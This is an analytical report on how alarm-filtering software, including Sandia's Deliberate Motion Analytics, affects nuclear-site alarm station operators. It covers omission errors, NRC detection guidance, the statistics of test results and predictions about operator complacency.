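In *Human Factors in Security* (2018), Speed, Woo and colleagues described an analysis of the operator's job based on documents and expert interviews. The operator's overall goal was to act as the "eyes, ears, triage, and communications center" for the site and its response force. They listed 10 sub-goals and 12 critical decisions, which together require 63 pieces of information.

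Besides watching screens, the operator has to find the cause of every alarm, decide who needs to know about it, and check that messages get through. If somebody has broken in, the operator sends the response force and helps guide it until a commander takes over at the scene.

The experts said they needed to know each alarm's exact location and sensor type to decide whether it was real. Speed and colleagues concluded that the experts were really trying to see whether recent alarms formed a path from the fence to something the site protects. Rain should set off sensors in scattered places, and an animal should leave a wandering trail. An operator who sees only some of the alarms has less of this pattern to judge by.

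Record-keeping can also hinder operators. The standard procedure required them to acknowledge every alarm, and the interface had them record its cause through a series of menus. When several alarms came in quick succession, even the interface's developer could not keep up.

### Hiding alarms that are probably harmless

Galiardi, Verzi and colleagues, in *Physical Security Assessment Using Temporal Machine Learning*, proposed putting software between the sensors and the operator. When a sensor raises an alarm, the software analyses the video leading up to it and classifies the cause. The software's confidence determines what the operator sees and what kind of error the operator can make.

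| Software's conclusion | What the operator receives | Possible error if an intruder caused the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, with high confidence | Nothing, though the software logs the alarm | Omission error, if other information showed the intruder |
| Uncertain | A warning with the software's best guess | Commission error, if the operator accepts a wrong guess without checking |
| Intrusion, with high confidence | An alert | Failure of compliance, if the operator dismisses it |

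The operator's corrections of the software's uncertain guesses would also show when it needed retraining. Its confident mistakes go straight to the log, so somebody would have to review a sample of the hidden alarms to find them.

The researchers tested whether their software could tell which surveillance clips of a fence line showed a person. The best version was right about 93% of the time, slightly worse than an earlier Sandia system that judged single frames.

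This accuracy figure doesn't give the filter's miss rate, because it combines missed people with false detections in empty scenes. It also covers every clip, whereas the filter would hide only those it confidently classified as harmless. A site would need to know how often the software does that to clips that show a person. The paper's closing paragraph also swaps "false negative" and "false positive", which confuses missed intruders with nuisance alarms.

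### Deliberate Motion Analytics

*Plan for the Vulnerability Analysis of Deliberate Motion Analytics Algorithm* (Russell, 2025) describes a newer system, Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA), which Sandia developed with the company Management Sciences. DMA combines detections from several sensors, such as radar, video and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), into tracks. It raises an alarm only when a track shows deliberate movement towards the site. A camera then turns to that place and gives the operator a picture.

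DMA therefore automates much of the judgement that the experts in the 2018 analysis described, and it has no middle category for doubtful cases. It sends its alarm through an on-off switch that works with existing alarm displays, so the operator learns nothing about the detections DMA rejects unless the site adds another display.

The most recent results are in slides from April 2026, *Security Systems of the Future for SMRs and Microreactors* (Russell, 2026). Russell reports that in tests beyond a site's fence, DMA detected all 35 attempts each by simulated intruders walking, running, crawling on hands and knees, and crawling on their bellies. Another series of at least 576 tests simulated the perimeter of a small reactor. Russell states that the results of both series exceeded the Department of Energy's requirements for perimeters, and estimates that a perimeter designed around DMA would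 cost 40% less than a traditional one.

DMA is still in development, and Sandia expects commercialisation to take until September 2028. After a briefing in July 2024, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked for an assessment of whether DMA had unacceptable vulnerabilities that earlier tests had not revealed. Sandia planned to complete the assessment by June 2026. According to the 2025 plan, the government will probably classify any weaknesses found, so outsiders may never learn how serious they are.

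### The case for filtering

In *The Impact of False and Nuisance Alarms on the Design Optimization*, Bandlow, Jones and colleagues (2016) modelled what happens when operators receive more alarms than they can assess. They used invented inputs because they had no data on real operators. Each alarm took 45 seconds to assess, so one operator working without a break could assess at most 1,920 a day. At their most sensitive setting, the 272 sensors on the model site raised 2,720 alarms a day. Three operators could keep up, but a lone operator could not, and the chance of intercepting an intruder fell to zero.

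A site that meets the NRC's design goal is far from this limit. The earlier example was a two-kilometre fence with twenty zones and forty alarms a day. At 45 seconds per alarm, a lone operator would spend 30 minutes a day on assessment, and would already be busy when about 2% of real alarms arrived.

Alarms come in bursts. Russell's 2025 plan includes a radar display from a brief rain shower, with about 100 nuisance alarms and one real one. If each reached an operator as a separate alarm, clearing them all would take about 75 minutes. An operator who took them in random order would get to the real one after 38 minutes on average, probably too late.

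Filtering might also help operators recognise real alarms. People tend to miss a target more often when it is very rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Speed and colleagues examined this in a pilot test with student interns, who searched 1,000 displays for a correctly formed letter T among misshapen Ts and Ls. In one group, only the final display contained a target, and 1 of the 13 participants found it.

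Speed and colleagues took this as a sign that requiring operators to clear every alarm may make them worse at spotting a real one. The result is striking, but the evidence is weak. Every group's final display contained a target, and in two groups that had seen targets more often, only 4 of 14 and 5 of 14 participants found it (29% and 36%). Everybody may have been tired after two and a half hours. The difference between 1 in 13 and 5 in 14 could easily be due to chance (exact test, p is about 0.16). Judging a video of a fence is also a very different task from finding a letter.

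Real alarms would also remain rare with filtering alone. Suppose one intruder comes every ten years. With forty alarms a day, one alarm in 146,000 is real. With a filter that lets through two a day, one in 7,300 is real, so real alarms are still much rarer than the single target in the pilot test.

Unannounced tests would change this far more. If somebody staged one intrusion a week in each of the twenty zones, staged intrusions would make up about 7% of the alarms without the filter and 59% with it. The tests would help only if operators didn't know when they were happening and had to judge each test alarm as if it might be real.

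### What US rules ask for

The NRC's guide to fence sensors, Regulatory Guide 5.44, recommends a system that detects at least 90% of intruders weighing 35 kg or more, with 95% confidence. *Topical Report for DMA* (Horowitz, 2026) examines how DMA would fit this guide and the regulations behind it. A site can meet the detection target with 30 detections in 30 tests. For alarm assessment, fixed cameras should send the alarm stations video of the event and the moments just before it. Alternatively, guards at fixed posts can watch the fence and report to both alarm stations.

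Horowitz concluded that a commercial plant could use DMA for detection and assessment, but only with performance testing and several exemptions or approved alternatives. The plant would most need exemptions if it removed the clear zone on either side of its fence. He also thought the NRC would probably want tests of individual stretches of fence, not just good results at Sandia's test area, because the ground, sunlight and wind vary around a real site.

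The guide dates from October 1997. NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* calls it technically out of date and says it does not account for new technologies. The commission published a draft revision in 2023, and in April 2026 Horowitz still called the new version "forthcoming". NRC's *Materials and Plant Protection (Division 5)*, a list of guides last updated on 8 September 2026, gives the 1997 version as the latest.

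These guides describe acceptable methods and do not bind sites. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) draft lists security staff's ability to assess alarms promptly as one factor in a system's effectiveness. According to Horowitz, the draft also states that both the site and a qualified independent body, such as a national laboratory, would have to test a novel system before the NRC considered it. Sandia is a national laboratory, but it helped develop DMA, so presumably another body would have to do the independent test.

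The binding rules may also change. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule, would replace detailed requirements for detection and assessment with performance criteria. The commission argues that modern technology can match or exceed what the older rules on lighting and surveillance achieved. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argues in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the rule would let owners dramatically weaken their protection to save money. Under performance criteria, sites might test operators and software together, since operators do much of the assessment, or they might test only the technology.

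### What 35 detections in 35 tests show

Suppose that a system detects each intruder with probability p, and that one test does not affect another. The chance of 35 detections in a row is then p³⁵. The 95% lower bound is the value of p at which such a perfect score would occur only 5% of the time:

p³⁵ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/35) = 0.918

Russell gives the lower bound on the detection rate as 92%. A system that missed 8% of walkers would have about a one in twenty chance of catching 35 out of 35, so the tests do not rule out a miss rate of up to about 8%. The true rate could also be 1% or much less.

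The same calculation gives a lower bound of 90.5% for 30 detections in 30 tests, which is just enough to meet the guide's target. Horowitz describes another option, in which a site tests weekly and needs 50 detections in 52 weeks. This is slightly easier to pass, because a system that detects exactly 90% of intruders would succeed about 10% of the time, compared with 4% for the 30-test option. Showing 99% detection with 95% confidence would take 299 detections in a row.

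Combining the four kinds of intruder gives 140 detections in 140 tests and a lower bound of 97.9% on the detection rate. But this assumes that DMA detects all four equally well, which the tests can't establish.

The evidence on nuisance alarms from beyond the fence is thinner, because Sandia counted them for only 28 hours. Even if none had occurred in that time, the true rate could have been as high as 2.6 a day at the same level of confidence, while the guide's limit is one per zone per day. A count that short also can't cover the range of weather a site has in a year.

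None of these percentages includes the operator. The Department of Energy calls a sensor's response "sensing" and uses "detection" for sensing followed by assessment, whereas the NRC uses "detection" for the sensor's response alone. Bandlow and colleagues give the standard formula for detection in the Department of Energy's sense:

probability of detection = probability of sensing × probability of correct assessment

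If a system raises an alarm for 92% of intruders and the operator correctly assesses 90% of those alarms, the site detects 83% of intruders (0.92 × 0.90). This calculation assumes an omission rate of 100%, meaning that the operator never notices an intruder without an alarm.

### When a hidden alarm leads to an omission error

Whether the operator could have done better depends on what the station still had available when the filter hid the alarm.

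| What the station had at the time | If the operator did not respond |
|---|---|
| Live video of the intruder on a screen, or on a camera the operator could select | Omission error |
| An alarm from a separate sensor, such as one on a door | Omission error |
| A log entry with video that the operator could open in time | Omission error |
| A log entry that the operator could open only after the intruder had gone | System failure |
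| No picture, other alarm or log entry | System failure |

The log is the most doubtful case. If the filter hides 38 of the 40 alarms a day, an operator who promptly opened every log entry and spent 45 seconds on each would be doing nearly all the work the filter was supposed to save. Few sites would buy a filter and then require this. Operators could in principle check the hidden alarms, but the site would have arranged the job so that nobody did.

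A site could make the log easier to use by keeping small still pictures of recent hidden alarms on a side screen. Operators might then recognise a person at a glance.

### How many intruders could get past both

If the site with the two-kilometre fence staged 1,000 intrusions and its filter failed to raise an alarm for 8% of them, the filter would miss 80. The table uses three omission rates for the operator: 3% and 41%, from people without and with an aid in the flight experiment, and 100%, as assumed in the standard formula. The right-hand column shows the results if a quarter of the filter's misses leave nothing that the operator could see in time.

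| Omission rate | Intruders missed if every filter miss is visible somewhere | Intruders missed if a quarter of filter misses are not visible |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2 (0.24%) | 22 (2.2%) |
| 41% | 33 (3.3%) | 45 (4.5%) |
| 100% | 80 (8%) | 80 (8%) |

When the operator is very attentive, nearly all the missed intruders in the right-hand column are system failures. In that case, keeping video and showing it promptly would help more than any further effort to make the operator watch.

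These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. One set of tests ruled out only miss rates above 8%, so the true rate may be far lower. But the tests measured how well DMA detects people who move in a few planned ways, and a determined intruder may behave differently.

The omission rates come from students watching four gauges. The 3% rate, for students who had no aid, is particularly hard to apply to alarm stations because an operator without a filter still depends on sensors to show where to look. Nobody watches twenty zones of fence as closely as those students watched four gauges, so even an excellent operator would probably miss more than 3% of intruders who set off no alarm.

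Multiplying the two rates also assumes that the intruders the filter misses are no harder for people to see than other intruders. That assumption may be wrong here, as it was for cancers on mammograms.

The table also leaves out the benefit of filtering. Suppose the filter lets operators concentrate on the remaining alarms, so that they wrongly dismiss only 2% of the real ones. If the omission rate is 41% and every intruder the filter misses is visible somewhere, the total miss rate is 3.3% + 0.92 × 2% = 5.1%. If the unfiltered sensors raise an alarm for every intruder, the filter reduces total misses whenever operators without it would wrongly dismiss more than 5.1% of real alarms. Even if operators noticed none of the intruders the filter missed, this threshold would be only 9.8%.

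The case for a filter depends heavily on how often operators wrongly dismiss real alarms today. Sandia's pilot test suggests that this could happen often, but its participants were student interns searching for letters, so it can't establish the rate for operators.

### Predictions for operators

Sandia's 2018 papers and its 2025 and 2026 accounts of DMA don't report any test of working operators using such a filter. Speed and colleagues wanted to follow their pilot test with a study of people with alarm station experience, varying the interface and the share of alarms that were real. Until researchers publish such a study, any prediction about operators has to rely on studies of students, pilots, radiologists and airport screeners.

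Operators who have never seen the filter miss an intruder will probably overlook its first miss, even if the intruder is visible on a screen. Randomised experiments with simulated flying and with prescribing provide good evidence that an aid raises the omission rate. The evidence that most people overlook the first miss is much weaker, and comes mainly from ten students in a spacecraft simulation who had never seen the aid fail.

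To test this, a site could have one group of operators work with the filter for a month while another group receives every alarm. It could then stage an intrusion visible on a live screen and hide the alarm from both groups, while someone else watches that stretch of fence. The prediction would be wrong if most of the operators with the filter noticed the intruder. If they did as well as the other group, that would be evidence against the idea that filters make people watch less. Each operator can be tested on a first miss only once, so a convincing test would need operators from many sites.

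A better filter would probably make operators check even less, but a large enough improvement would outweigh the lost checking, as in the earlier comparison of two aids.

The filter should help most when alarms come in bursts, and it probably won't make operators watch the cameras more on a quiet night. If each alarm takes 45 seconds, cutting forty alarms a day to two saves under 29 minutes, or less than 10 minutes per eight-hour shift. The flight experiment gives little reason to expect operators to spend that time on extra checks.

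Nuisance alarms do little to keep operators watching the fence. With thirty minutes of assessment a day spread over twenty zones, an operator sees each zone for 90 seconds, or 0.1% of the day. The alarms might still keep an operator awake. Speed and colleagues mention the worry that operators need nuisance alarms to stay alert, and the drone experiments on boredom give some reason to take it seriously.

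The prediction about bursts rests on simple arithmetic and a model with invented inputs, so the evidence for it is moderate at best. It would be wrong if operators who received all 100 alarms in a simulated rainstorm found the intruder as quickly as those with the filter. The prediction about quiet nights has weak support, because people in the gauge experiment did very well when watching was their only task. It would be wrong if camera logs showed that operators with the filter checked many more cameras, and those operators also caught more staged intrusions that raised no alarm.

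When operators have to acknowledge every alarm, a supervisor can ask why somebody dismissed a real one, but no operator has signed for an alarm that the software closed. A site might respond by telling operators that they remain responsible for hidden alarms, but this will probably have little effect on the omission rate. Reminding people of their responsibility did not make them check hiring software more, and imposed accountability had no significant effect on airline pilots, who resemble operators more closely than students do. These experiments are moderate evidence at most, because neither was a direct test. A clear fall in omission errors among operators who received only the reminder would refute the prediction.

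Telling each operator how they did on unannounced intrusions that the filter hides is more likely to work. Expecting individual feedback kept up the effort of people who checked automation in pairs, and feedback was part of the training that helped the spacecraft students. But nobody has tried this with alarm station operators, and the support for it is weak. The idea would fail if operators randomly chosen to receive this feedback for several months caught no more hidden intrusions than their colleagues.

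The proposed rule could reduce other opportunities to practise. It would cut required tactical response drills from four a year to two, and each member of a shift would have to take part in a full attack exercise every three years instead of every year. The NRC argues that established training programmes are strong enough to allow these changes. Full exercises test the whole defence, so they are an expensive way to find out whether one operator notices a person on a screen. A staged intrusion with a hidden alarm needs little more than a volunteer at the fence and someone to supervise the test.

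Two alarm stations that share a filter will both get no alarm when it misses an intruder. If each operator overlooks 41% of the filter's misses, and their errors are independent, both would overlook 17% of them. The real figure will probably be well above 17%, but it can't exceed 41% unless having a second station makes each operator less attentive.

This prediction has better support than those about workload and accountability. In the experiments on pairs, adding a second person helped much less than it would have if the two had watched independently. But those people worked in the same room, and operators in separate stations may feel more responsible for their own screens. The prediction would be wrong if both stations in a pair missed the same staged intrusion only about as often as the product of their individual omission rates.

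A site could avoid much of the problem by sending unfiltered alarms to one of the stations. Suppose the operator there wrongly dismisses 10% of real alarms and the operator behind the filter overlooks 41% of the intruders it hides. If their errors are independent, about 4% of those intruders would go unnoticed at both stations. The operator receiving unfiltered alarms would still have to deal with every nuisance alarm, which takes half an hour on an ordinary day but could take much longer in heavy rain.
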